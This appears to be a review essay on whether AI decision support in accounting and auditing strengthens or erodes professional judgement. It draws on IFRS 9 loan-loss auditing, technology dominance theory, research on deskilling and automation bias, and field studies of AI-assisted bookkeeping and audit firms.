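# Human Oversight of AI in Accounting and Auditing: Does Decision Support Preserve or Erode Professional Judgement?

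## Professional judgement and the two ways AI enters accounting work

Accounting means recording what an organisation owns, owes, earns and spends, and preparing financial statements from those records. Auditing is the independent examination of those statements, and ends in a signed opinion on whether they present the organisation's finances fairly. Much of both jobs is routine, but a smaller part involves decisions for which the rules allow more than one answer, such as what a doubtful debt is worth or whether a struggling company will last another year. Accountants call what they bring to such decisions professional judgement. AI tools now do some of the work around these decisions, and sometimes propose the decision itself, while a named person still signs. Accountants, regulators and researchers disagree about how this affects that person's judgement.

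### Judgement and scepticism

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published *Professional Judgement Guidance* in 2022. It uses the definition in the auditing standard ISA (UK) 200, under which auditors exercise professional judgement when they apply training, knowledge and experience, within auditing, accounting and ethical standards, to decide what to do in the circumstances of a particular audit. The idea also applies to the accountants who prepare the figures, and it matters most where rules alone do not settle the question.

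Professional judgement should be accompanied by professional scepticism. The international auditing standards, written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), define scepticism as "a questioning mind", alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical assessment of the evidence (restated in IAASB, 2025). Auditors must plan and carry out the whole audit with this attitude, recognising that the accounts may be materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to affect a reader's decisions. An auditor can have one quality without the other. An expert who believes everything the client's managers say has knowledge but lacks scepticism, and a beginner who doubts every figure equally cannot yet tell which doubts matter.

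### One estimate from start to finish

A bank's allowance for loans that borrowers will not repay calls for both. Under IFRS 9, the accounting standard for financial instruments in force since 2018, a bank must estimate its future credit losses and set that amount against its loans before the losses happen. The allowance is an accounting estimate, an amount in the accounts that nobody can measure exactly. In simplified form, and leaving out discounting, the expected loss on one loan is

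expected loss = sum over scenarios of (weight × probability of default × share lost on default × amount owed)

where each scenario is a possible course of the economy and the weights add up to one. While a loan's credit risk has not risen significantly since the bank granted it, the bank counts only defaults that could occur in the next twelve months. Once the risk has risen significantly, the bank counts losses over the loan's whole life, which can be much larger. Accountants speak of the loan moving from Stage 1 to Stage 2.

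The bank's own staff produce the number and the auditors test it. For *IFRS 9 Banking Audit Methodology and its Application* (2023), the regulator, the FRC, examined how the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) do this testing and read working papers from one bank audit at each firm.

Auditors first establish which data items feed the bank's models, such as whether a borrower is in arrears. They reconcile totals between the loan system and the models' input dataset, and trace a sample of loans back to the source. Credit modelling specialists then check the calculation by independently rewriting parts of the bank's model and comparing the results. Some teams also use automated tools to re-perform the staging of every loan. These checks have right answers, which anyone with the same inputs and rules should reach.

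An arithmetic check cannot show whether the assumptions are sound. In an invented example, a bank would lose 40% of a £100,000 loan if the borrower defaulted. The bank puts the probability of default at 2% in its central scenario and 6% in a downturn, and weights the two at 70% and 30%. The expected loss is £560 plus £720, or £1,280. With weights of 80% and 20%, it would be £1,120. Across £10 billion of such loans, the difference is £16 million, even though both calculations are correct.

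Banks also choose their own criteria for a "significant" rise in risk. After the models have run, managers add amounts to cover what the models miss, as many did for Covid-19. The FRC describes these post-model adjustments as usually highly subjective, and says they occasionally contribute more to the year's charge than the models do. An auditor can recompute an adjustment, but it is debatable whether the bank needed it or has already counted the same bad news in its scenarios.

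Auditors can challenge a bank's figures. Their economists can build their own range of plausible scenarios, and their modellers can build a "challenger" model and compare its answer with the bank's. On one of the audits in the FRC's review, the team and its experts pressed the bank on its scenarios until management recognised an additional adjustment. Re-running the bank's model would only have reproduced the gap that the adjustment corrected. The FRC also criticised audit work that showed little understanding of how the models respond to the economy, such as why expected losses might rise by only 1% when property values fall by 5%.

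Finally, the team weighs the differences it has found, stands back and decides whether the allowance as a whole is acceptable. It then has to record its reasons, and the file should let someone who was not involved follow the evidence and the alternatives. The FRC found that some teams had left certain models out of their testing without enough evidence to justify doing so, which is a failure of judgement, or at least a failure to document it.

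*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) sorts accounting work by stage and by the kind of thinking it demands, and shows that every stage, including data and calculation, contains both mechanical work and judgement. The paper treats work as mechanical if the criteria and assumptions are already fixed, because a second person can then check the output by tracing or recomputing it. Recomputing is not enough if accepting the output means choosing among defensible assumptions or deciding which evidence to believe. For the allowance, the division is roughly as follows.

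| Step | Tracing or recomputation can check | Someone must choose or weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Loan data | Balances, dates and arrears agree with source systems | Whether the evidence about the future economy is complete |
| Calculation | Model output and staging under fixed rules | Whether the model suits these loans |
| Assumptions | The arithmetic of an adjustment | Default rates, scenario weights, the need for an adjustment |
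| Conclusion | Whether the figure lies in an approved range | Whether the allowance as a whole is reasonable |
| Documentation | Disclosed figures agree with the working papers | The reasons for preferring this answer |

### Who does the work and who reviews it

Audit firms staff this work as a pyramid. Juniors, many of them trainees studying for their qualification, do most of the tracing and matching. Seniors run the day-to-day work and check the juniors' work. Managers plan the audit, deal with the client and review the more difficult areas. The engagement partner decides the largest questions and is responsible for the audit opinion. On many audits, including those of listed companies, an engagement quality reviewer from outside the team also challenges the main judgements. Specialists such as economists advise, but the FRC stresses that the auditor cannot delegate the judgement to an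 expert. Finance departments inside companies have a similar hierarchy, from analyst to controller to finance director.

The system depends on people passing the right matters upwards. In one of the FRC's illustrations, a trainee is testing a company's provision for bad debts. He notices that it rests on assumptions about the economy and on how the company has grouped its debtors. He also knows that the company's loan agreements depend on its level of current assets, so the company's management has a motive to keep the provision low. The audit budget is nearly spent and he feels pressure not to use the partner's time. He still tells his manager that the partner should be involved, and the manager arranges a meeting. The trainee does not make the judgement himself, but nobody senior would have looked at the provision if he had not been uneasy about it.

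In another illustration, a trainee checks an unusually large year-end grant payment against the agreement, the bank statements and the accounting policy. Everything agrees, but he still raises the payment with his manager. Unlike the trainee, the manager knows that the government department is heading for an underspend and would like to avoid one. The review brings together the trainee's knowledge of the detail and the manager's knowledge of the context.

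The pyramid is also how the profession trains its people, since today's juniors will be managers in a few years. The University of Manchester's *Helping accountants use generative AI responsibly and effectively* describes a project in which researchers observed the accountancy firm Beever Struthers. They count client contact, on-site fieldwork and mentoring among the things that form professional judgement. A tool that takes over juniors' tracing and matching therefore changes their training as well as what the audit costs.

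### Advice and automation

Accountants have long used decision aids, which are tools that structure or recommend a professional decision. These aids include paper checklists, expert systems (programs of hand-written rules) and language models. For professional judgement, who decides each case matters more than the technology.

In advisory mode, the AI recommends and a person decides. An AI tool might read a borrower's file and suggest moving the loan to Stage 2, or propose a range for the downturn weight, and the auditor accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. Some designs require the auditor to write down an estimate before seeing the AI's answer. Researchers call this kind of step cognitive forcing because it makes the user think first.

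In automated mode, the AI decides or acts by default, and people handle exceptions, check a sample or oversee the process as a whole. The tool might collect the loan data, stage all 100,000 loans, clear those that match the bank's own staging and pass 300 mismatches to a senior. Nobody looks at the other 99,700. Human judgement shifts to the people who decide what counts as a mismatch and those who ask whether 300 is a believable number.

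Agentic AI, which plans and carries out several steps toward a goal with some autonomy, makes the automated mode easier to build. In its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (March 2026), the FRC foresees such tools performing audit procedures under human oversight, with the firm and the engagement partner remaining fully responsible. KPMG planned to pilot "orchestration agents" in 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026), these choose which other agents suit a task and launch the steps that follow, in work on physical assets and company revenue.

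Firms often describe both modes as having a "human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews or approves the AI's output before it takes effect. The phrase covers a wide range of practices. For example, a manager who approves 400 staging recommendations in an afternoon is formally working in advisory mode, but the process is close to automated mode.

### How reliance goes wrong

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People miss that mark in both directions.

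Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. The FRC illustrates commission with a trainee who runs software to find high-risk journal entries, the individual postings in a company's books. The software flags entries that staff posted at weekends. She knows that this finance team regularly works weekends, yet she plans extra tests on all the flagged entries because a specialised program marked them as unusual. An error of omission could occur if an auditor has read that a borrower's largest customer has collapsed but never opens the loan file because the AI did not list the loan as risky.

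Complacency is monitoring a system too little because it usually works. For example, a senior stops opening invoices after seeing a matching tool pair them with payments correctly all year. There may be no error yet, but the senior would no longer notice one.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people discount advice because it comes from a machine. An auditor might dismiss an AI estimate that the bank's allowance is £20 million too low, but take the same figure seriously from a colleague in credit modelling. Huang and colleagues cite accounting experiments that document this aversion, and conclude that designers should aim for neither blanket acceptance nor blanket resistance.

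Deskilling, which concerns the person more than the single decision, means losing a skill through disuse or never acquiring it because a machine does the work that teaches it. A manager who has not rebuilt a loss calculation for five years may be slow to notice that one looks odd, and a manager who never traced a loan to its source as a junior may not notice at all.

### What accountants and auditors use in late 2026

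Accountants now commonly use AI at work. Chartered Accountants Worldwide, a network of professional institutes, commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 2,925 members and students of 12 institutes between June and September 2026. *Accountants embrace AI as training lags* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that 83% of the working accountants used AI at least weekly and 41% used it daily, while 43% of respondents had received AI training through their employer. The usage figures are based on 2,334 answers, and the people who took part may be keener on AI than their colleagues. *AI gives chartered accountants more time for strategic work, study finds* (Umesh, 2026) reports that 54% of the same respondents called their own organisation's adoption of AI ad hoc or emerging.

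Someone who uses AI weekly may only use it to tidy an email. In a survey by Karbon, a software vendor that sells AI to accountants, the most common use was communication, at 77%, followed by meeting transcripts, at 59%, CFOtech UK reported. The University of Manchester researchers warn that AI summaries can lose context, which is what the manager supplied in the grant case, so even tasks that seem remote from judgement may affect it.

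The tools reach further in audit. The FRC lists current and potential uses including matching documents to samples, checking the arithmetic of financial statements, summarising minutes, translating, sorting contracts and fully automating certain procedures. KPMG (2025) announced agents for vouching expenses (checking them against supporting documents) and for finding liabilities that a company has failed to record, along with a tool that drafts material for disclosure checklists. EY (2026) announced a global roll-out of agentic AI to support 160,000 audit engagements. CPA Practice Advisor's *EY Rolls Out Agentic AI in Assurance Across Its Global Network* reports that the roll-out covers 130,000 staff and that EY expects the technology to support all audit activities from end to end by 2028. Company accountants have their own tools. Bramwell's (2026) *KPMG Introduces Month-End Close AI Assistant*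 describes one that automates routine entries and looks for discrepancies when a business closes its books each month.

Smaller firms are more hesitant. Jones and Highley (2026), in *AI*, see a growing divide between the six largest audit firms and a wider market that is mostly waiting, although some mid-sized firms have built their own systems. The large firms' announcements are also sales material. They show which tools staff have available, but very little about how often auditors overrule them. KPMG's *Audit and Assurance* presents agents in every phase of the audit as a way to free staff for judgement and scepticism, which is a prediction about how they will use the time saved.

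The Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS, 2026) reports that 72% of accounting professionals in a year-long study it commissioned feared that generative AI could produce errors or reach incorrect decisions. ICAEW's *Will 2026 be AI's year?* (2026) describes an example from consulting rather than auditing, in which Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for an AU$440,000 report to the Australian government after references invented by AI reached the final draft.

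### Two ways for judgement to fail

The question of whether AI support preserves or erodes judgement has two parts. The first is whether an auditor with AI makes a better or worse decision on the case at hand, such as an allowance, than she would have made alone, and whether she catches the AI when it is wrong. Experiments can answer this if the researchers know the right answer, or at least a defensible range, and vary whether the AI's advice falls inside it.

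The second question is whether auditors who have used the tool for years can still do the work, or judge someone else's, without it, and whether people who trained with the tool ever reach the level of those who trained before it. Answering this requires tests of unaided performance, on the same people over time or on comparable groups with different histories of use. An hour-long experiment is not enough. A good result on the first question does not imply a good one on the second, since a tool could improve every allowance it is used for this year while eroding the skill its reviewers will need when it fails.

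## The case that AI support erodes accountants' judgement

Accounting researchers worried about how decision aids affect judgement long before language models existed. In the 1980s the large accounting firms promoted expert systems as a way to cut labour costs and share scarce expertise, but about a decade later they had almost completely abandoned them. In 1998 the accounting academics Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance to explain why. It is still the main theory behind the claim that AI support erodes judgement.

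Arnold and Sutton use "dominance" to mean that a decision aid takes primary control of a decision from the person using it. They argued that people who know less than the aid make worse decisions with it, and that everyone who keeps using it gradually loses skill. TheorizeIt's *Theory of Technology Dominance* (2011), an online reference entry, reproduces the theory's eight propositions in full.

### Who relies on a decision aid

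The first four propositions concern reliance, since an aid that people ignore cannot dominate them. Relying on an aid means working its output into one's own decision, and people do this to varying degrees. Arnold and Sutton made it depend on four things:

reliance = f(task experience, task complexity, familiarity with the aid, cognitive fit)

Task experience includes whether someone has developed their own strategies for the task. Complexity is how mentally demanding the task is for them. Familiarity is how comfortable they are with a decision aid through use or training. Cognitive fit is how closely the aid's way of reaching an answer matches the user's usual way.

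Among people with low to moderate experience, reliance on a decision aid falls as experience grows (proposition 1). Reliance rises with the complexity of the task (proposition 2). When experienced people find a task complex, their reliance also increases with their familiarity with the aid (proposition 3) and with cognitive fit (proposition 4). Without these, they have little reason to make the effort of using it. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) explain in *How Much Automation Is Too Much?* that complexity, familiarity and cognitive fit are irrelevant for real beginners, because the aid is their only feasible way to solve the problem.

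A trainee checking a bank's loan-loss allowance, for example, will probably accept whatever weight the tool gives to a downturn, because she has no method of her own. A credit specialist will consult the tool only if the loans are difficult, she has used it before, and it treats unemployment and house prices roughly as she would. Otherwise she will use her own spreadsheet.

Tests have mostly supported this part of the theory. Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, name a 2005 experiment by Hampton as the only one to test all four propositions together. Hampton found strong support for three, but could not test the one on familiarity because every participant rated their familiarity as high. Sutton and colleagues also count a 2020 dissertation by Williams as strong support. Williams analysed more than 4,900 transactions from an organisation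 that used a decision aid, and found that people relied less on the more complex aids. Sutton and colleagues suggest that an aid's complexity may be a fair proxy for task complexity. If so, that result counts against proposition 2.

Firms increasingly require staff to use particular systems, which often leaves auditors little choice. Experience therefore protects them less than the first proposition implies.

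### Why novices make worse decisions

Propositions 5 and 6 are about decision quality once someone relies on the aid. When the user's expertise does not match the aid's, less knowledgeable users are at greater risk of making a poor decision. When the two match, greater reliance is associated with better decisions.

Firms build these aids to hold knowledge that novices lack. A novice still has to gather and interpret the data, however, and she cannot tell whether the aid's answer is reasonable. A trainee might record a borrower's missed payments as an administrative delay. The model would then return a low expected loss, and she would not know what loss is normal for such a loan. An expert could catch the mistake when entering the data or when reading the result. Arnold and Sutton pictured the expert's aid as an "electronic colleague", with which the user exchanges views and shares control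 as two experts would. Under the theory, AI can therefore improve decisions, provided the user knows enough to disagree with it.

In 2002, Masselli and colleagues studied tax software with prompts about the risk of a return being audited. Less experienced users lost confidence in their decisions and overpaid tax. More experienced users took in the prompts without overreacting, and made better decisions with the system than without it. Arnold, Collier, Leech and Sutton found a similar split among insolvency practitioners in 2004. Their system made novices' decisions more biased, but reduced bias in decisions by partners, directors and managers.

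Seow (2011), in *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes*, showed that a decision aid's design can cause errors of omission. Participants looked for weaknesses in internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent or detect errors and fraud. One version of the aid made them mark each control on a set list as present or absent. The other showed a similar list but let them write down strengths and weaknesses freely. People using the stricter version found fewer of the weaknesses that were not on the list. Since both groups saw much the same information, the difference probably came from how the aid made them work. This matters for audit because, as Seow points out, designers can rarely anticipate every issue a user should consider.

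### How long use wears down skill

According to proposition 7, continued use of an aid deskills auditors in the area where they use it. Sutton and colleagues explain this using research on expertise. An expert has stored many patterns, each linked to a suitable response, and recognises them in new cases. People acquire these patterns by working through cases and keep them through use. A novice who gets the answer from an aid can finish the task without learning the pattern. An expert who stops doing the task (a "skill layoff" in the literature) slides back towards the level of a novice.

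Glover, Prawitt and Spilker (1997), in *The Influence of Decision Aids on User Behavior*, described part of this mechanism a year before the theory appeared. They argued that inexperienced people may approach an aided task mechanically, without becoming actively involved in the judgement. They compared aided with unaided work to examine whether an aid that demands no active thought interferes with learning. They also examined whether people would rely on an aid they knew left out relevant features of the case. If people do, warning them about a tool's limits will not be enough.

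McCall, Arnold and Sutton tested learning directly in 2008. One group of novices studied management accounting with a computer system that gave them easy access to information, while another group searched printed materials. The computer group did better on projects during the training. Several weeks later, the researchers took all the materials away and tested both groups again. The computer group had retained significantly less and performed worse. The study measured this difference over weeks rather than a career.

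Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, studied auditors at three major international firms. The auditors had about six years' experience on average, according to Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Can Knowledge Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* Dowling and colleagues asked them to list the key business risks common to clients in an industry they knew, without using their firm's software. Auditors whose usual system gave them little decision support listed more relevant risks. Dowling and colleagues called this evidence preliminary, and the caution is justified because the auditors were not randomly assigned to firms. Differences in recruitment, training or clients could account for some of the gap.

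Stuart and Prawitt (2012) compared auditors from two firms. Those from the more formalised firm, which allowed less independent judgement, did as well as the others on two simple tasks but significantly worse on two complex ones. This makes it a little less likely that the other firm simply hired better people, who should have done better on the simple tasks too, unless those tasks were too easy to show a difference.

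Loss of skill among experts is harder to document, because researchers have to observe the same people before and after years of using a system. Sutton and colleagues rely mainly on evidence from one corporate finance department, whose staff could no longer do a task after a system had done it for several years.

Proposition 8 extends the argument to the whole profession. It states that broad, long-term use of an aid slows the growth of knowledge in its field. Arnold and Sutton reasoned that a field advances when many experts share differing ideas, and that experts have fewer ideas to share if they all learn from the same system or lose skill by using it. For instance, if every auditor learned to weight economic scenarios from the same few tools, an auditor's "challenger" model might repeat the bank's own assumptions. Proposition 8 is best read as a conjecture. Sutton and colleagues admit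 that it is even harder to test than the proposition on deskilling, since it is unclear how anyone would know that a field had stagnated. They also allow that designing new technology could itself advance a profession's knowledge.

### What the later versions add

In their 2018 restatement, Sutton and colleagues asked researchers to spend less effort on why people rely on aids and more on the effects of that reliance. They also described how the propositions form a cycle, in which relying on a system reduces users' skill and less skilled users rely on it more. If people who work with these systems never develop expertise, eventually all users will be inexperienced and have to rely on the system. A firm could therefore be pleased with its results every year while its ability to check the system declined.

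In the extension, published in a journal in 2023, Sutton and colleagues try to explain when and why the damage occurs. They give particular weight to how restrictive and transparent the system is and to the user's expertise.

A restrictive system confines the user to a set path. Dowling and Leech (2007) studied the systems of five international firms and developed a definition of restrictiveness for audit software in *Audit support systems and decision aids*. Under the extended theory, the more restrictive the system, the more novices focus on completing the steps and the less on the decision those steps support. They also notice surface features, such as two borrowers both being retailers, but miss deeper relations, such as both borrowers depending on the same failing shopping centre. Firms have good reasons to want restrictive systems, which enforce the firm's method and produce consistent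 files for regulators. Novices also prefer to let a system lead them through a task, a finding Sutton and colleagues cite from *The Effects of Decision Aid Structural Restrictiveness on Cognitive Load* (Malaescu and Sutton, 2015).

A system is transparent if the user can see how it gets from information to recommendation. Sutton and colleagues expect experts to work better with transparent systems and to lose skill faster with opaque ones, especially those using AI techniques that nobody can explain. But users may not read the explanations they are offered. In one experiment the paper discusses, experts relied on an aid to some degree but showed no sign of looking up the information about its strategy.

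The extension is more pessimistic about experts than the original 1998 theory, which treated them as fairly safe as long as they worked with the aid as they would with a colleague. Some designers have since proposed adaptive systems, which let experts choose when to take part in a decision and when to leave it to the machine. Sutton and colleagues accept that this may help in the short term, but they predict that experts who are busy and trust the system will take part less and less, until long gaps in practice leave them prone to the same errors as novices. An audit manager who sees only the exceptions that an automated tool escalates is in a similar position.

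The extension also replaces cognitive fit with "cognitive congruence", the match between the aid's reasoning and what the user believes an expert's reasoning would look like. Because that belief may be wrong, an auditor could rely on a tool for seeming expert, whether or not its answer is sound.

Much of this remains untested in accounting. Sutton and colleagues took the ideas about inattention from research on automated warning and monitoring systems, and those about memory from research on internet search. They say researchers still need to test whether either set of findings holds for the interactive aids that professionals use.

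### The illusion of competence

In a 2014 case study, Dowling and Leech examined the audit support system of one Big Four firm. New auditors felt empowered by the system and thought they were better auditors than their predecessors because they could complete tasks so easily. But experienced colleagues doubted that the juniors could perform without it. Reviewers complained that they had to sign off every minor working paper in the system before moving on to the high-risk areas.

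Sutton and colleagues explain the juniors' confidence with psychological research on internet search. Fisher, Goddu and Keil found in 2015 that people who search for explanations online overestimate their own knowledge, and that this overconfidence spreads to related tasks. Members of a team also rely on one another's memories, but each contributes knowledge, whereas someone who depends on a search engine may remember only where to look. Audit software gives similarly quick access to standards, templates and guidance, so an auditor may mistake what the system supplies for what she knows.

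Overconfidence of this kind would make juniors less likely to pass difficult matters upwards. The uneasy trainee in the FRC's bad-debt illustration would have had no reason to go to his manager if he had believed the software had handled the provision and he understood the result.

The evidence for an illusion of competence among auditors is limited. Dowling and Leech recorded what juniors believed about themselves and what seniors doubted, which does not show that the juniors were wrong. Sutton and colleagues also cite interviews in which junior auditors admitted that they did not understand the automated tasks they were completing. Those juniors knew they lacked competence, so they were not under the illusion.

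### The argument in premises

The case rests on four premises, with support of uneven quality.

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| Inexperienced accountants rely on an aid because they have no other way to do the task, and firms increasingly require everyone to use one. | Hampton's experiment supports the effect of experience. Dowling and Leech's 2014 case study shows a firm imposing a system. |
| People who know less than the aid make mistakes when its prompts mislead them or its list leaves something out. | Masselli and colleagues found overreaction to prompts. Seow found omissions. |
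| People develop and keep judgement by doing the work that the aid takes over. | Glover and colleagues proposed a mechanism. McCall and colleagues found weaker retention, and Dowling and colleagues found a gap among working auditors. |
| People do not notice what they have failed to learn. | Dowling and Leech's 2014 case study found confident juniors and doubtful seniors. |

If all four premises are true, a firm that relies on AI for long enough will have reviewers who approve work they cannot judge, and who depend on the AI more as their own ability declines. The argument depends most on the third premise, because without it novices' errors would go away as they gained experience.

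### Objections and replies

All of these studies predate generative AI. Unlike an expert system or a checklist, a language model can answer questions that nobody anticipated and discuss its answers with the user. On Seow's task, it might have suggested the weaknesses that the fixed list left out. Sutton and colleagues reply that, although the technique has changed, both kinds of system exist to make scarce expertise more widely available.

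That reply is more convincing for learning than for omissions. McCall's novices retained less because information came to them easily, and a language model makes it easier still. Findings about rigid lists apply less to a tool that has no list. Transparency may have worsened. Seethamraju and Hecimovic (2025), in *AI Use in Auditing*, point out that an AI model can identify outliers without explaining why they stand out or what an auditor should look for. Jędrzejka (2026), in *The AI paradox*, argues that this opacity and the automation of basic tasks reinforce each other. Juniors who have not done the basic work are less able to question an answer when they cannot see the reasoning behind it. Jędrzejka accepts, however, that AI can support learning when people use it reflectively.

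Critics can also object that experiments on decision aids often use students, who have no client, no reviewer and no career at stake. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effects, and it makes such experiments weak evidence about partners. The objection is less serious for novices, because a first-year trainee was a student a few months earlier. Dowling and colleagues also found their gap among auditors with years of practice. Short studies of novices therefore provide the stronger evidence on causation, while comparisons between firms are more realistic but cannot establish cause.

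Some of the lost skills may not be worth keeping. An auditor does not need to be able to add up a ledger by hand, for example. Sutton and colleagues raised a version of this objection in 2018. They suggested that future experts might be people who know which AI component to use at each stage of a decision, and that it may be a mistake to measure expertise by what a person can do unaided. They still held that professionals will need today's deep knowledge of their field, as well as an understanding of the algorithms.

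A lost skill matters only if a reviewer needs it to recognise a wrong answer. Much of what McCall's novices forgot was probably facts and rules, which an accountant can look up. But an auditor who cannot name the main risks in a client's industry will not notice when the software leaves one out.

Erosion may also depend on how firms design their tools, and the theory's own supporters have produced evidence for this. Arnold and colleagues trained 67 novice accounting professionals for three days, during which each completed six re-enacted client engagements with a computer system. Some used a screen that grouped information the way experts do, and others used a generic layout. Some automatically received explanations suited to their current level, and others had to ask for them. Both the expert layout and the automatic explanations led the novices to organise their knowledge more like experts.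 The training was too short to show whether the gain lasts, but the novices were learning while they did the work. Arnold and colleagues observe that firms build their systems mainly for efficiency and documentation, and give little thought to what users learn.

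## The case that AI support strengthens accountants' judgement

Supporters of AI compare accountants who use it with accountants as they work now, who disagree with one another, run short of time and see only a fraction of a client's records. A tool does not have to be very good to help by that standard. People who fear erosion instead compare accountants who use AI with the experts those accountants might otherwise have become.

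### Inconsistency, time and evidence

Two competent auditors can read the same loan file, and one may give a downturn a 20% weight while the other gives it 30%. Part of the gap may reflect differences in what they know about the borrowers. The rest may come from accidents, such as which papers each read first or how tired they were, and is hard to defend as professional judgement. A tool that gives both auditors the same comparable cases and questions should reduce the accidental part, although it could also push both towards the same wrong answer.

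Auditors are also short of time, like the trainee in the FRC's bad-debt illustration. Much audit work is slow and needs little thought. Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, cite research in which drones and automated counting software cut inventory counts from 681 hours to 19. Supporters expect auditors to spend the time saved on estimates and on explanations that do not quite make sense.

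AI can also widen the evidence auditors examine. Auditors test samples because they can't read everything, whereas software can look at every journal entry. EY's audit platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal-entry data a year, according to the business journalist Christopher Alkan. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 journal entries are fraudulent. An auditor who picks 60 entries at random has about a 6% chance of drawing even one of them. If software checks all 100,000 and flags 2,000, including 80 of the fraudulent ones, someone still has to work out which 80 they are, and that takes more judgement than checking a random sample.

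The argument depends on how firms use the time they save. A firm that saves 660 hours on stock counts could spend them on its clients' hardest estimates, but it could also take on more clients or cut its fees, neither of which would strengthen judgement.

### Choi and Xie's study of bookkeeping

The best numbers for this case come from *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025), a field study of generative AI by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. A partner firm gave them access to its data. They surveyed 277 accountants in November 2024 and March 2025. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) explains that nine of these accountants worked for the partner firm and nearly all the others used its software. Choi and Xie also analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies.

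AI software classifies transactions, summarises contracts and looks for anomalies in the books. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that about 10% of the accountants it covered used AI in their daily routines and another 10% had never tried it.

Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than non-users and logged more billable hours. Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week. They spent more of their time talking to clients and on quality assurance, so at least some of the saved time went to the work that supporters hope AI will free accountants to do.

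The 55% may mean that AI users dealt with the same clients more often rather than taking on more clients, which would keep the books more up to date. CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025) reports that the number of unique clients did not differ significantly overall.

Choi and Xie also measured the quality of the records and found that companies whose accountants used AI had ledgers 12% more granular, meaning that they sorted transactions into more separate accounts. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, gives the example of a broad payroll category that AI helped break down into bonuses, benefits and meals. AI users also closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. The average close took 21.6 days, so the difference is roughly between 22 days and 14.

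Detail and speed are useful. An unusual bonus is easier to spot on its own line, and a manager who sees March's figures in mid-April can still act on them. But neither detail nor speed measures accuracy. A bookkeeper can spread transactions over more accounts and put more of them in the wrong ones, and can close the books faster by skipping the review.

Murray reports that nearly half of the accountants said generative AI helped them meet deadlines more reliably and improve accuracy, but 62% were concerned about errors, 43% about data security and 37% about job stability.

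### Adopters, non-adopters and a pilot experiment

All the estimates of time, client support, ledger detail and closing speed compare people or companies that used AI with others that did not. Well-run practices may adopt new software earlier, and may already have closed their books quickly before they had any AI. Choi and Xie acknowledge this problem in the public registration of their experiment, noting that the accounting firms in the study chose to use AI. The survey has a further weakness because nearly everyone in it was already a customer of one AI vendor.

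The original plan would have dealt with more of this. In *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, Choi and Xie (2024) registered the whole project as a randomised controlled trial in November 2024. The revised registration of April 2025 relies mainly on the partner's field data and adds an experiment, for which they planned to recruit about 300 accountants. Participants would categorise transactions and reconcile accounts in software with or without AI. The registration lists 50 accountants with AI, 50 without and 200 who answer surveys, so the randomised comparison would include only about 100 of them.

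Choi and Xie report a pilot in which participants randomly assigned AI assistance worked faster and categorised accounts more accurately than those without it. Random assignment makes this the most credible causal estimate, and it supports the narrow conclusion that AI can improve a simple bookkeeping task. It does not show how much of the 55% or the 7.5 days AI caused.

### Who steps in when the AI is unsure

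The software attaches a confidence score to its recommendations. In the study, experienced accountants were more likely to intervene when the score was low, while junior staff were more likely to accept the output even when the system had marked it as uncertain. CFO Dive quotes Choi and Xie as saying that less experienced accountants may also make the opposite mistake and under-use the AI's suggestions. Both mistakes reduce the benefit they get from the tool.

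A one-standard-deviation increase in experience was also associated with a 6% increase in the use of AI for categorising transactions and a 3% decrease in its use for accruals. Accruals are income or costs recorded in the period they belong to, before cash changes hands, and they often require an estimate. Experienced accountants therefore seem to have handed over more of the mechanical work while keeping more of the judgement for themselves. This pattern gives some support to critics of the theory of technology dominance, which predicts that reliance rises with complexity.

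The juniors' behaviour is much less encouraging, since accepting flagged output looks like the kind of novice error the theory predicts. The problem may also extend beyond juniors. MIT Sloan quotes Choi and Xie's concern that accountants in general still tended to follow the AI when it suggested diverging categories for uncertain transactions.

I am wary of reading too much into the seniors' interventions. Overriding a correct suggestion also counts as an intervention, so a higher rate is good only if the changes are mostly right. The setting also matters. Murray notes that people used these tools mainly for bookkeeping and that audit, tax strategy and valuation remained largely untouched. Choosing between two expense accounts takes much less judgement than deciding whether a bank has allowed enough for its bad loans.

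### Audit firms before generative AI

Researchers who study whole audits can rarely see which teams used AI. In two archival studies of the years before generative AI, researchers therefore used the hiring of AI specialists as a proxy. In both, they searched employees' CVs for terms such as "machine learning" and then looked at what happened to audits and jobs.

Fedyk and colleagues (2022) studied the 36 largest US audit firms from 2010 to 2019. They measured audit quality mainly by restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. When a firm's share of AI staff rose by one standard deviation over three years, its clients were 5.0% less likely to restate their accounts and 1.4% less likely to make a material restatement. Fees were 2.1% lower three years later. Firms had 7.1% fewer accounting employees after four years, and the cuts fell on junior staff.

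Law and Shen studied 648 local offices of 163 US firms between 2011 and 2019. They compared the change in each office after it first hired AI staff with the change over the same period in offices that had not yet done so. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between offices, such as location or culture. Offices that hired AI staff ended up with 4.3% more auditors, mostly at junior and middle levels, and their job advertisements listed more soft skills, such as cognitive ability and customer service.

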